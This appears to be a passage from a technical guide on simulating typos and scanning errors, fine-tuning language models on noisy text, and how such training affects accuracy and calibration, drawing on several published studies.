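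Realistic noise also reduces accuracy less. The same study tested Gemma-3-4B on maths problems in English, German, French and Hindi with three kinds of noise, one of which consists of real edits from Wikipedia's revision history. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Typo rate | Random letters | Wikipedia edits | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
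| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

At a 10% rate, MulTypo and the Wikipedia edits are about equally harmful. At higher rates MulTypo is much milder, and over five tasks and three rates it did the least harm in 12 of 15 comparisons. MulTypo may be too gentle. However, it doesn't change numbers, which helps on maths problems, and some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one that has a different meaning. The comparison doesn't show which is closer to what people type.

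A keyboard model can only imitate typing slips. According to Sperduti and Moreo, linguists distinguish mistakes, which come from carelessness or tiredness, from errors, which come from not knowing the correct form. Someone who writes "definately" probably believes it is right, and the "a" key is not next to the "i" key. Lists of common misspellings can supply errors like this. Sperduti and Moreo call the result "hybrid" noise, because people made the errors but a program put them into clean sentences. A list covers only the words on it, though, and may not record how often each misspelling occurs.

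A typo corpus, which pairs real errors with their corrections in context, can supply the frequency of each operator. The company's own messages would be the most relevant corpus. If a clerk corrected a few hundred of them, the company could count how often each operator occurs and set its generator to match.

Scanned text needs a separate error model. A program lines up raw scanned text with a corrected version, counts how often the scanner reads each character or group of characters as something else, and draws errors in the same proportions. *MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs from historical documents in English, French and German. In the English documents, about 60% of the character errors were wrong characters, 30% were missing characters and 10% were extra characters. In the French documents, extra characters were the most common error.

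The errors also depend on the typeface. Old German print has a long form of "s" that scanners misread as "f" or "l". One German passage contains "Bürgermeistet" for "Bürgermeister" (mayor) and "undvon" for "und von", where the scanner lost a space. Scanners are unlikely to swap neighbouring letters as typists do, so typing noise is a poor substitute for scanning noise. Because its letters are newer and cleaner than these documents, the company should count the errors in its own scans.

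### French, Korean and Japanese

The language affects which operators make sense. The key next to "a" is "z" on a French keyboard and "s" on an English one. French writers also leave out accents, which can produce another word, as when "facturé" ("billed") becomes "facture" ("invoice"). This is harmless for sorting messages, because both words relate to billing.

A Korean keyboard has a key for each letter, and the software groups the letters into syllable blocks. For example, 한 contains three letters, and hitting ㅓ instead of the neighbouring ㅏ produces 헌. Most software stores each block as one character, so a generator written for English would delete or replace a whole syllable at once, which a single slip rarely does. A generator for Korean should split the blocks into letters, make the error and regroup the letters. Even then, some slips produce real words. 결제 (payment) and 결재 (a manager's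 approval) differ by one letter, typed with neighbouring keys, and sound almost the same.

Japanese writers usually type a word by its sound and then choose from the spellings that the software suggests. "Seikyū" can become 請求, a request for payment, or 性急, which means "hasty". Every character in the wrong word is correctly formed, so no operator in the table above could produce this error. MulTypo doesn't support Japanese or Chinese. Its paper describes Chinese as a similar case and suggests simulating the errors at the stage where the writer types the sound or picks a suggestion. The same approach should work for Japanese.

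### Setting the rate

Some studies state the amount of noise per character and others per word. If each character has an independent chance $c$ of being wrong, a word with $L$ letters contains at least one error with probability

$$w = 1 - (1 - c)^L$$

At a character rate of 10%, this gives the 41% for five-letter words mentioned earlier, and 65% for ten-letter words. A character rate of about 2.1% would corrupt only 10% of five-letter words. Two papers that both report "10% noise" may therefore differ fourfold in the number of damaged words if one means characters and the other means words.

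Swapped letters make the comparison even harder. "I was chraged twice this mnoth" has errors in two of its six words, a word error rate of 33%. It has 25 letters, so counting each swap as one error gives a rate of 8% per letter. But the usual character error rate counts only insertions, deletions and substitutions, so each swap counts as two errors and the rate is 16%.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but real errors tend to cluster. Piryani and colleagues measured both rates in scanned text, as did Todorov and Colavizza (2022) in *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models*. The third column below gives the word error rate the formula predicts for five-letter words.

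| Scanned text | Character rate | Predicted word rate | Measured word rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (Piryani and colleagues) | 9.9% | 41% | 26% |
| French (Piryani and colleagues) | 5.2% | 23% | 19% |
| English (Todorov and Colavizza) | 7.5% | 32% | 15% |
| French (Todorov and Colavizza) | 6.4% | 28% | 19% |
| Dutch (Todorov and Colavizza) | 28.6% | 81% | 54% |

The measured word rate is lower than the prediction in every row, and less than half of it in one. Several errors often fall in the same word, and a few bad pages contain many of the errors. A generator that copied only the character rate of the first row would damage 41% of the words instead of 26%. To avoid this, it can choose a rate for each page, then choose which words to damage, and then decide how many errors each word gets. The table omits German because its corrected text is unreliable. Piryani and colleagues blame leftover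 scanning errors for the low scores that raters gave to questions based on that text.

A generator's actual typo rate may also differ from the rate it was set to. In *Unsure but Certain*, a program tried to replace 60% of the words in maths problems with misspellings from a Wikipedia list of 3,212 entries, but it changed only 15.9% of them because most words were not on the list. MulTypo multiplies its typo rate by the number of words and rounds the result. At a setting of 10%, a six-word message gets one typo (a rate of 17%) and a four-word message gets none. For short messages like those in a help form, the company should therefore count the words that actually changed.

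The rate of synthetic errors should also vary from message to message. Many customers make no errors and a few make a lot, so training data with exactly one typo in every message misrepresents both groups.

### When noise destroys the answer

Noise should make the answer harder to find without removing it from the text. Suppose one customer asks "Why was my account charged?", which belongs in billing, and another asks "Why was my account changed?", which belongs in technical support. Deleting one letter from either message can produce "Why was my account chaged?" If both questions are equally common, the best a model can do is assign each department a confidence of 0.5.

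Noise training keeps the original label, so the corrupted copy of the first message still has "billing" as its answer, with a target probability of 1. In a very large training set this would do little harm, because the corrupted text would appear about equally often with each label, and the model would get the lowest NLL by giving each department 0.5. But a fine-tuning set is small, and the model may train on only the billing version, several times. It can then lower its loss by giving billing a probability near 1, although nothing in the text justifies that. Guo and colleagues saw networks raise their confidence in this way on clean training data, where the evidence for the answer was present.

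Replacing the "r" in "charged" with "n" is worse, because the message then has no spelling error and is clearly a question about a changed account, but its label is still billing.

The generator can prevent many of these cases by rejecting any typo that produces another dictionary word. It can also leave "not" and "never" unchanged, as Delaunay's audit did. For the remaining ambiguous messages, the company can discard the corrupted copy and generate another, or replace the label with the probabilities a careful reader would assign.

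Which other text needs protection depends on the task. In a maths problem, changing 15 to 51 changes the answer, so MulTypo skips digits and number words such as "three" and "hundred". An order number usually doesn't affect which department should get a message, so the help form's generator can corrupt it. The generator should leave the instructions and the list of departments clean, because the company writes them. Protecting numbers makes the noise a little less realistic, since people mistype them too.

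### Altered numbers in the diffusion study

*Unsure but Certain* shows how hard it can be to tell whether noise has damaged the answer. LLaDA solved 37% of maths problems with random character swaps and 76.5% with the listed human misspellings, although the two kinds of noise changed a similar share of words. Its AUROC was also lower with the swaps, at 0.575 against 0.633.

Numbers seem to be the obvious explanation, since the swaps could alter them while the answer key stayed the same, and the misspelling list contains no numbers. If a swap turns 15 into 51 and the model correctly solves the new problem, its answer won't match the key, and the model will look overconfident because of an error in the test.

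However, the paper's own checks don't support altered numbers as the main cause of the damage. In 46% of the swapped problems every number survived, and AUROC on these was 0.550, slightly lower than the 0.564 on the rest. The researchers also used a second language model to judge which problems still had the same numbers and question. It passed 28% of them, and LLaDA's accuracy on those was 33%, below its overall 37%. If altered numbers explained most of the damage, both AUROC and accuracy should have been higher on the intact problems. The two checks agreed only slightly more often than chance on which problems were intact, so at least one of them is a poor guide to whether a problem can still be solved.

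LLaDA's 76.5% accuracy with human misspellings is also hard to believe, because the paper gives its accuracy on clean problems as 56%, so the misspellings would have raised it by 20 points. The runs probably differed in some other way, so the gap between 37% and 76.5% can't be attributed to the difference between artificial and human noise.

The difference in AUROC is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the swapped problems runs from 0.517 to 0.633, and its upper end matches the result for human misspellings. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different random swaps, the average over four versions was 0.600. The human misspellings may have harmed the ranking less, but much of the apparent difference could be chance.

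Protecting numbers is still sensible, because changing the numbers in a problem but keeping the old answer makes the label wrong. But the study doesn't show how much protecting them affects accuracy or confidence.

### Applying the noise and checking it

The generator should change the raw text before the tokenizer sees it, so that the model receives a typo such as "mnoth" as the same tokens it would get if a customer had typed it. Shuffling or deleting tokens afterwards would create sequences that no typing error produces. A computer can store "é" either as one character or as "e" followed by a separate accent. Converting all text to the one-character form before adding typos prevents a deletion from removing only the accent.

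For training, the generator can draw new errors on each pass through the data, which makes it harder for the model to memorise one misspelling per message. For tests, every model should get the same corrupted text, and the company should repeat the test with several sets of random errors. In *Unsure but Certain*, AUROC was 0.575 with one set of swaps and 0.626 with another, although the model and noise settings were the same.

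Before training, someone should read perhaps a hundred corrupted messages next to their originals. It helps to show a second person only the corrupted versions and ask which department each belongs to. If this person often disagrees with the labels on messages whose originals were clear, the noise is too heavy or the protection too weak. The company can also mix artificial typos with real ones and ask colleagues to tell them apart. Symbols in the middle of words would immediately show which typos are artificial.

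### From artificial errors to real ones

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2018) found that training a translation model on artificial errors did not prepare it for real misspellings. Training on real misspellings did, but it made translations of clean text noticeably worse.

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues got a better result with a wider range of artificial errors. Each training word had a 60% chance of staying clean and a 10% chance each of a deletion, insertion, substitution or swap. They chose the inserted and substituted letters at random, ignoring keyboard layout. They tested the models on real misspellings from French and German Wikipedia edits and from corrected Czech essays.

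The German test text contained as many real misspellings as the available lists allowed, which was 39% of its words. On this text, the model trained on clean text scored 12.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model trained on noise scored 23.3. On clean German text, they scored 34.2 and 33.5 respectively, so training on noise recovered half of the loss from misspellings while lowering the clean-text score by less than one point. It recovered 28% of the loss in French and 21% in Czech.

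Deletions mattered most. Leaving them out of the German mix lowered the score by 8.4 points, compared with 4.5 for insertions, 3.1 for substitutions and 0.3 for swaps. Training on substitutions alone was slightly worse than training without noise. Karpukhin and colleagues think Belinkov and Bisk's earlier attempt failed because it used no deletions or insertions. They suggest these two errors help because they change the distances between letters, which forces the model to rely less on exact positions. That may be specific to their models, which built each word from short sequences of letters. In a subword model, a swap can break up a familiar word just as thoroughly as a deletion, so there is little reason to expect the same ranking of error types.

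A varied mix of errors may matter more for accuracy than making each error realistic, but calibration probably depends more on realism. A model should be less confident on a misspelled message the more often such misspellings hide the answer, so a generator that hides the answer more often than real typos do would teach the model too much doubt. Karpukhin and colleagues measured only translation quality, so their results can't confirm this.

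Their method did not help with posts from Reddit. Scores went from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and from 23.6 to 24.1 in the other direction. These posts stand out for their slang, new words, emoticons and abbreviations, while misspellings are not especially common. The abbreviation "catho" for "catholique", for example, always drops the same five letters. If the company's customers write like this, it will need real examples of their messages, because random character errors will almost never produce such forms.

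## Fine-tuning on noisy text and its effect on accuracy

Once the company has a noise generator, it can add artificial typos to some of its training messages, keep the correct department as the label, and fine-tune its model on them. The goal is to sort more misspelled messages correctly without getting worse on clean ones. In published experiments, one small model regained about half of the accuracy it had lost to typos and lost none on clean text, while some larger models got worse on both clean and lightly misspelled text. These experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether confidence still exceeds accuracy after the training.

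### The training recipe

The company should split its labelled messages into training, validation and test sets before it adds noise. Otherwise a message could end up in the training set and its misspelled copy in the test set. Duplicates cause the same problem, and Brom removed 240 exact copies of test items from the training data before fine-tuning.

Corrupting half of the training messages is a reasonable start. Brom did this, and Tao and colleagues did it with the sentence pairs for one of their models. The other half stays clean because many customers make no errors. However, a message selected for noise may not change. If each word has a 10% chance of a typo, a six-word message stays clean 53% of the time, so selecting half of a set of six-word messages alters fewer than a quarter of the set. The generator should therefore put at least one typo into every message it selects.

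The noise can be fresh in each epoch (one pass through the training data) or fixed in advance. With fresh noise, the model may see the same message with "charged" in one epoch, "chraged" in the next and "chaarged" in a third. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, used fixed noise and added four misspelled versions of every training example, which made the data five times as large and left only a fifth of it clean. The larger dataset makes comparisons harder, because a model may improve simply from training on more examples. Fresh noise keeps the number of examples the same. None of the studies discussed here compares the two methods directly, so the reasons to prefer fresh noise are convenience and a lower risk of memorising particular typos.

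The evidence is better for mixing several kinds of noise. Tao and colleagues trained BERT as an embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors so that similar sentences get similar vectors. At a character noise rate of 10%, the ordinary version kept 52% of its clean-text quality. A version trained on character noise kept 59%, but did slightly worse on clean text. Training on character noise helped only with character noise. A mixture that also included keyboard typos and missing words protected the model against character noise at least as well and preserved its resistance to missing words.

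The next choice is which weights to train. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. Low-rank adapters, known as LoRA, leave each original weight matrix $W$ as it is and train two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product adjusts it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Adapters need much less memory, and removing them restores the original model.

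It is unclear whether full fine-tuning or adapters work better with typos. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared the two on GPT-2, an early generative model, but only with wrong labels. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 75.5% after full fine-tuning and 73.9% with adapters. The company can reasonably choose by model size, using full fine-tuning for a model of a few hundred million parameters and adapters for one of several billion.

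The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, can matter more than any of these choices. Tao and colleagues took already trained models and trained their last four layers further on pairs of clean and noisy text. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, noise changed the models' outputs less than before, but task accuracy fell to almost zero. At $10^{-6}$, the models kept their accuracy on clean text but gained only 5 to 8 points on noisy film reviews. Brom trained Laya's main network at $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ without a collapse, so the safe learning rate differs between models. Because a model that gives the same useless answer to every input is also unaffected by noise, the company has to check accuracy on clean text during training.

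The pseudocode below puts these steps together and also trains a control model without noise.

```
split the labelled messages into train, validation and test
make one fixed noisy copy of validation and one of test

for seed in [1, 2, 3]:
    for share in [0.0, 0.5]:             # 0.0 is the control run
        model = load_pretrained(seed)
        order = random_generator(seed)
        noise = random_generator(seed + 1000)

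        for epoch in [1, 2, 3]:
            for batch in shuffle(train, order):
                inputs = []
                for message in batch:
                    text = message.text
                    if noise.uniform(0, 1) < share:
                        text = corrupt(text, noise)   # at least one typo
                    inputs.append(instructions + departments + text)
                loss = negative_log_likelihood(model(inputs), batch.labels)
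                update(model, loss)

            measure accuracy on clean and noisy validation messages
            save the model

        choose the epoch with the best average of the two accuracies
        measure accuracy on clean and noisy test messages
```

The separate random generators ensure that both models receive the messages in the same order. Misspelled words often need more tokens, and Laya's multilingual version drops everything past 1,024 tokens without a warning, so a long message could lose its last sentence in the noisy copy but not in the clean one.

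### Why the control run matters

Comparing the noise-trained model with the model the company started from can be misleading, because fine-tuning on clean examples alone also improves accuracy on noisy text. In Brom's measurements on Portuguese text with mixed noise, Laya was right 64.6% of the time as released and 93.9% of the time after fine-tuning on clean examples only, a gain of 29 points without any artificial typos.

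A fair test of noise training needs a control model trained on the same examples and labels, with the same number of updates and random seeds, but without noise. Both models should be tested on clean and noisy text. The benefit of noise training is the difference between the two models' accuracy on noisy text, and its drawback is any loss of accuracy on clean text.

Repeating both runs with several seeds shows how much the results vary by chance. This takes little time with a small model. Brom fine-tuned Laya on 11,274 examples in less than two minutes on one graphics card.

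### A small model that improved on noisy text

Laya is an open decision model that returns a probability for each option the caller supplies. It is an encoder, which reads the whole input at once instead of generating text word by word. It puts a marker in front of each option, computes a vector at each marker, and uses the same small network to turn each vector into a score. Because all options share this network, the company could add a fifth department without rebuilding the model. The multilingual version has 322 million parameters.

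Brom tested it on short requests to a digital assistant, such as "open temperature", with five possible intents for each. The main noise condition combined keyboard typos in 10% of the words with swapped neighbouring words, missing punctuation and missing accents. Typos caused most of the loss in accuracy. For the model fine-tuned on clean Portuguese text, typos alone lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 94.4%, and the full mixture lowered it to 93.9%.

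Brom applied a randomly chosen kind of noise to half of the training items and compared the result with the same recipe without noise. The table gives the differences in percentage points, averaged over three seeds, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Language | Change on clean text | Change on noisy text |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | +0.3 (−0.1 to 0.8) | +1.6 (0.7 to 2.4) |
| English | +0.3 (−0.2 to 0.8) | +0.8 (0.1 to 1.5) |

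In Portuguese, noise training raised accuracy on noisy text from 0.930 to 0.946, compared with 0.964 on clean text. Out of 1,000 requests, noise had caused 34 additional errors, and noise training eliminated 16 of them. The training needed no additional labels.

Brom describes the clean-text result as "non-inferior" with a margin of 2 points, meaning the interval excludes a loss of more than 2 points. A company might find even a one-point loss unacceptable, but the intervals here exclude losses greater than 0.1 points in Portuguese and 0.2 in English. With only three seeds, though, the intervals may understate how much the result would vary if someone trained the models again.

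The gain on noisy text is less certain in English, where the interval nearly reaches zero. Brom chose the main noise condition before running the experiment but still calls the analysis exploratory. The same operators generated the training and test noise, so the gain on real errors could be smaller.

Noise training may also teach a model to guess common answers when the text is unreadable. Fine-tuned versions of Laya have already learned how often each intent occurs. When Brom gave two of them an empty request and a harder set of options, they chose the right intent for 44% and 37% of the items, compared with 20% expected from random guessing. Guessing a common intent may be sensible for a hopelessly garbled message, but it would misroute complaints that belong to a small department. The company should compare the two models' accuracy for each department as well as overall.

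### Larger models with mixed results

Tao and colleagues applied noise training to two larger, generative models. They trained all 1.5 billion weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they used adapters with about 0.5% as many trainable weights. The two tasks were sorting news items into four topics (AG-News) and labelling film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2). Each noise-trained model had a control trained on clean inputs.

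The summary reports accuracy gains of 13% on news at a character rate of 30%, and of 5%, 6% and 19% on film reviews at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. These figures are percentage points. For example, accuracy on news at the 30% rate rose from 46% to 59%, a relative increase of 28%. The summary also describes clean accuracy as preserved, but it gives results for only two of the four combinations of model and task. The table shows all four, as differences in points between the noise-trained model and its control.

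| Model and task | Control on clean text | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, news | 67% | +1 | −3 | +2 | +6 | +5 | +13 |
| 1.5B, film reviews | 90% | −3 | −2 | −2 | −5 | −3 | +5 |
| 7B, news | 76% | −4 | −5 | −3 | −6 | −5 | +5 |
| 7B, film reviews | 91% | 0 | +1 | +5 | +2 | +6 | +19 |

In the second and third rows, the noise-trained model was less accurate on clean text and at every noise rate up to 20%. Averaged over the four rows, noise training lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on clean text and 2.3 points at a noise rate of 5%, and raised it by 0.5 points at 10%. The only clear gain was 10.5 points at 30%.

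A 30% character error rate is far higher than in ordinary typing, and a help form would rarely receive such text. At that rate, 83% of five-letter words contain an error, and the control models labelled only 55% to 57% of the film reviews correctly, where guessing would get about 50%. The 5% and 10% columns are more relevant, although even at these rates 23% and 41% of five-letter words, respectively, contain an error.

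Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The smaller control model's accuracy on film reviews rises from 79% to 81% when the noise rate goes from 10% to 15%, though more noise should not improve accuracy. The results have no error margins, and every figure in a row comes from the same pair of trained models, so one unlucky training run could lower a whole row. An accuracy of 67% on four broad news topics is low for a fine-tuned model, and better training settings might have changed the comparison.

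After Tao and colleagues trained models on character noise, the average shift that such noise causes in next-token probabilities fell from 0.30 to 0.17 at a 10% noise rate. Training on text with missing words but no typos also gave an average of 0.17, though the two averages cover different numbers of models, nine and six. Perhaps any further training would have made the outputs steadier. The reported comparison can't rule this out because it has no control group with the same amount of extra training on clean text. A smaller shift also doesn't prove that the answers improved, as the collapsed models in the learning-rate experiment show.

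### Why clean accuracy can fall

The amount of noise may influence how fine-tuning affects accuracy. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* varied the amount from 20% to 40%, with character errors in about 10% of the words in each corrupted input. It trained GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment, question answering and translation, and tested them only on clean text.

For most of these combinations, more noise made little difference. At the 40% level, sentiment accuracy was at most 0.4 points lower than after training on clean text, and translation scores changed by at most 0.3 BLEU points. The largest loss was 2.0 points, for Llama-2 on question answering. GPT-2's score on the same task rose by 8.5 points, but it had fallen slightly at the 20% and 30% levels, so the jump probably reflects an unusual run. Llama-2's loss also comes from a single run and may be unrepresentative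 too.

Wrong labels reduced accuracy far more than typos did. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered Qwen2's sentiment accuracy from 94.4% to 57.7%, while typos at the same level lowered it by 0.2 points. A typo that changes which department is correct makes the original label wrong, so a generator that introduces such typos could do more damage than its typo rate suggests.

Size alone doesn't predict how much accuracy a model loses when it is fine-tuned on noisy text, although a small model might lack the capacity to learn many misspellings without losing something else. GPT-2, the smallest of the three with 124 million parameters, declines slightly but steadily on sentiment and translation as the noise increases. But Laya, which is less than a twentieth of the size of Qwen2.5-7B, lost nothing on clean text, whereas Qwen2.5-7B lost 4 points on news and none on film reviews.

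Jones and colleagues give the clearest example of a third cause, lost distinctions between similar words. Their method, from 2020, replaces words before the model reads them:

1. It takes the 100,000 most frequent words and links any two that a single typo could turn into the same string.
2. It puts linked words into groups and replaces every word with the most frequent member of its group.
3. It treats an unknown string as a typo of the most frequent word that could have produced it.
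4. It trains BERT on the replaced text.

The strict version puts all words connected by such links in the same group. "Charged" and "changed" are in the same group, so BERT would receive the same word for both, even when the customer spelled it correctly. A milder version separates some frequent words, but a few typos are then assigned to the wrong group.

Jones and colleagues tested these methods against a program that searches for the most damaging typos. The program can make one change to each word but must keep the first and last letters the same. Under these rules, "the movie was miserable" has more than 431 million possible versions. The table gives average accuracy on six language tasks.

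| System | Clean text | Typos chosen to cause errors |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT with noise training | 83.1% | 12.2% |
| BERT with strict groups | 72.7% | 70.6% |
| BERT with milder groups | 76.1% | 73.4% |

The groups make BERT almost immune to these typos. Many altered sentences become identical after the replacement, so the researchers could check nearly all possible versions. With the milder groups, accuracy was still 71.3% when an answer counted only if it was right for every version. But these groups lowered accuracy on clean text by 10 points, and the loss reached 15.5 points on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

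Noise training also lowered BERT's score on clean text by 3 points. The drop was 7.6 points on RTE, which has the smallest training set, and between 1.2 and 3.4 points on the other tasks. Noise training rewards the model for giving the same answer when the letter that distinguishes "charged" from "changed" is missing. This does not force the model to treat them as the same word, but a model that learns it too well may pay less attention to that letter in clean text. This would also explain why a small training set is risky, since it has few examples of word pairs that the model must tell apart.

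The training data in this experiment was four-fifths noisy, and any word in the noisy copies could contain a typo. Brom's training data was half noisy with much lighter errors, and the loss of accuracy on clean text disappeared. Karpukhin and colleagues had errors in about 40% of their training words, and their German translation model also lost little performance on clean text. The studies differ in too many ways to identify one cause. Still, a company whose model loses accuracy on clean text could sensibly start by reducing the share of noisy messages and rejecting typos that make two words with different meanings look alike.

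### When a clean-text loss is worth accepting

Suppose noise training raises accuracy by $g$ points on misspelled messages and lowers it by $c$ points on clean ones. If a fraction $q$ of all messages contains typos, overall accuracy changes by

$$qg - (1-q)c$$

which is positive when

$$q > \frac{c}{g+c}$$

Brom's best estimate is that noise training slightly raises accuracy on clean text, so there is no trade-off. Even at the least favourable ends of both Portuguese intervals, a gain of 0.7 points on misspelled text and a loss of 0.1 on clean text, noise training raises overall accuracy if more than 12.5% of messages are misspelled. On film reviews, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 5 points at a 30% character noise rate and lost 3 on clean text. More than 37.5% of the reviews would have to be that noisy for overall accuracy to rise. Reviews with less noise would make the result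 worse, because the noise-trained model also lost accuracy at lower noise rates.

Jones and colleagues' word groups raise accuracy by 66.8 points under attack and lower it by 10.1 points on clean text. By the same formula, they improve overall accuracy once 13% of messages contain deliberately chosen typos, which is a surprisingly low threshold. Using them could make sense for a spam filter, because spammers have a reason to search for such typos. Customers asking for refunds don't, so a company using the word groups on their messages would lose ten points of accuracy on ordinary text for protection it hardly needs.

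The formula gives every error the same weight. If clerks already review most misspelled messages, an extra error on a clean message does more harm, and the company should require a larger gain on misspelled messages before accepting it.

### How much larger models could gain

Noise training can only undo the damage typos cause, so it helps little when typos barely affect a model. Tao and colleagues saw this when they trained finished models at the lower learning rate. They measured how often the most probable next token stayed the same with typos at a 10% character rate. Models that scored below 50% before noise training improved by 7 to 16 points, while those above 60% did not improve.

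*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* measured how much a single typo lowers the accuracy of three sizes of Gemma 2. Each model had to name words from their definitions, and was tested only on definitions it had answered correctly without typos. One random letter or digit in the most important word lowered accuracy from 100% to 86% for the model with 2 billion parameters, 93% for 9 billion and 95% for 27 billion. The largest model therefore lost about a third as much accuracy as the smallest. The test exaggerates the net loss because it left no wrong answers that a typo could turn into right ones, and it put the typo where it does the most harm.

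In the French study, where the errors were more ordinary, Qwen3-32B lost 0.68 points. If noise training recovered half of this, as it did for Laya in Portuguese, the gain would be about 0.3 points, or three messages in a thousand. The company would struggle to detect this gain, since a 3,360-question test has a margin of error of about 0.75 points for such a change, and a loss of a few tenths of a point on clean text could cancel it. For such a model, the company should first measure how much its customers' typos lower accuracy, and it may find no reason to train.

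Measuring how typos affect a model is more reliable than inferring the effect from the model's size. Within the Qwen2.5 family, Tao and colleagues found that typos at a 10% character rate shifted next-token probabilities by 0.306 in the 3-billion-parameter instruction model and by 0.362 in the 72-billion-parameter one. A larger shift need not mean more wrong answers, because a good model may reasonably predict more errors after a text full of them, which changes its next-token probabilities without any loss of understanding.

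In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) added typing errors to between 5% and 25% of the Korean syllables in 35,030 four-choice exam questions. Swapping letters inside a syllable breaks up the syllable block and leaves loose letters in the text. Averaged over the five noise levels, these swaps lowered the accuracy of the 2.4-billion-parameter version of EXAONE, a Korean and English model, by 3.5 points and that of the 7.8-billion-parameter version by 5.8 points.

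The larger model scored 47.2% on clean questions and the smaller one 41.9%, while guessing gives 25%, so the larger model had more accuracy to lose. But it also lost a larger share of its advantage over guessing, 26% compared with 21%. At the highest noise level, its accuracy fell by as much as 10 points. Missing spaces did almost no harm to any of the four models in the study. A company with Korean customers may therefore benefit far more from noise training than one with French customers, if its typo generator breaks syllables the way a Korean keyboard does. The size of that benefit is still unknown because Lee and Lee tried other remedies, such as asking the model to reason before it answers.

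## Whether noise training restores calibration

In theory, noise training can restore calibration, because the usual training loss rewards a model for lowering its confidence when a typo makes the answer doubtful. The effect in practice is almost unmeasured, and no published study seems to report ECE, Brier score or NLL before and after training on character noise. Experiments with images and other kinds of altered text give mixed results.

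### Why it could work

Fine-tuning normally minimises NLL, which is a proper score. Take the message "Why was my account chaged?" and suppose that 80% of the customers who send it meant "charged" and 20% meant "changed". If the model gives billing a probability of $q$ and technical support the rest, its expected NLL is

$$-0.8\log q - 0.2\log(1-q)$$

This is 0.93 at $q = 0.99$ and 0.69 at $q = 0.5$. The minimum, 0.50, is at $q = 0.8$, the true share.

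The same reasoning applies to every text the model could receive. Write $\tilde{x}$ for the text with its typos, $P(y \mid \tilde{x})$ for the true probability of answer $y$ given that text, and $p(y \mid \tilde{x})$ for the model's probability. The expected NLL on that text splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y P(y \mid \tilde{x}) \log p(y \mid \tilde{x}) = H(P) + \text{KL}(P \,\|\, p)$$

The first part, the entropy $H(P)$, is the uncertainty that remains however good the model is. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only when they are equal. The best possible model for a mixture of clean and noisy text therefore gives each answer its true probability given the corrupted text. It is right on 80% of the messages where its confidence is 0.8.

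Training on clean text doesn't directly optimize a model's confidence on typos. If "chaged" never occurs in the training data, the model's response to it doesn't affect the training loss, so its confidence there is a by-product of what it learned from other words. This is a good argument for noise training, and it applies to any type of model.

Whether noise training restores calibration depends on using a loss that compares the model's probabilities with the right label. A loss that rewarded the model for giving a clean message and its misspelled copy the same probabilities would work against calibration, because the model should be less confident about "chaged" than about "charged".

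### Where the argument breaks down

The argument is about the best possible model, and a real one can be much worse. Brom makes this point about proper scores in general, and Laya is an example. Its developer trained it with the usual loss and a reward built from three proper scores. One version still had an ECE of 0.232 on English requests because it was underconfident. The developer had fine-tuned that version on a different benchmark, so the fine-tuning did not cover requests of this kind.

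The company's most likely problem is too little data. Adding fresh typos in each epoch gives the model new spellings but no new labels. Every corrupted copy of a customer's message has the same label, so the model can learn to recognise the message by its undamaged words. It may then sort 99% of the noisy training messages correctly and learn a confidence of about 0.99 for misspelled text, but be right on only 75% of the misspelled messages from new customers. Guo and colleagues saw the same kind of overfitting on clean data, and adding typos doesn't remove the cause.

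Kim, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, trained RoBERTa on three classification tasks with clean text, once with all the training examples and once with a tenth of them, or about 500 to 900. Using the smaller sets raised ECE from 2.4% to 4.1% for classifying questions, from 4.1% to 7.4% for film reviews and from 9.5% to 11.4% for newsgroup posts. A company with a few hundred labelled messages can therefore expect overconfidence even on text without typos.

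Calibration can also suffer if the training noise differs from customers' real errors, because the ideal confidence depends on which errors customers make and how often. Suppose "Why was my account charged?" and "Why was my account changed?" are equally common, and customers type each word in place of the other 1% of the time. Technical support is then the right department for 99% of messages containing "changed". If the typo generator makes the same replacements in 10% of the training messages, the ideal model for that data assigns technical support a probability of only 0.90, which is underconfident by nine points. If the generator instead rejects typos that produce another dictionary word, the model learns to assign a probability of 1, which is overconfident by one point.

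When a misspelling is visible, the ideal confidence depends less on how often typos occur than on the mix of typos. "Chaged" could be "charged" or "changed" with one letter missing. If all deletions become twice as common, both explanations become twice as likely and the ideal confidence stays the same. But if customers leave out "r" more often than "n" and the typo generator drops both equally often, the ideal confidence differs between real and synthetic messages. The overall rate does matter when one explanation requires more typos than the other. A real model may not distinguish these cases so precisely. After training on many unreadable messages, it might become less confident whenever it sees a typo, even a harmless one such as "mnoth" for "month".

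*Navigating Noise* (Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023) cites an image experiment in which networks trained on one type of noise were more accurate than people on that type but not on others. If a model is less accurate on a new type of error but just as confident, its calibration fails too.

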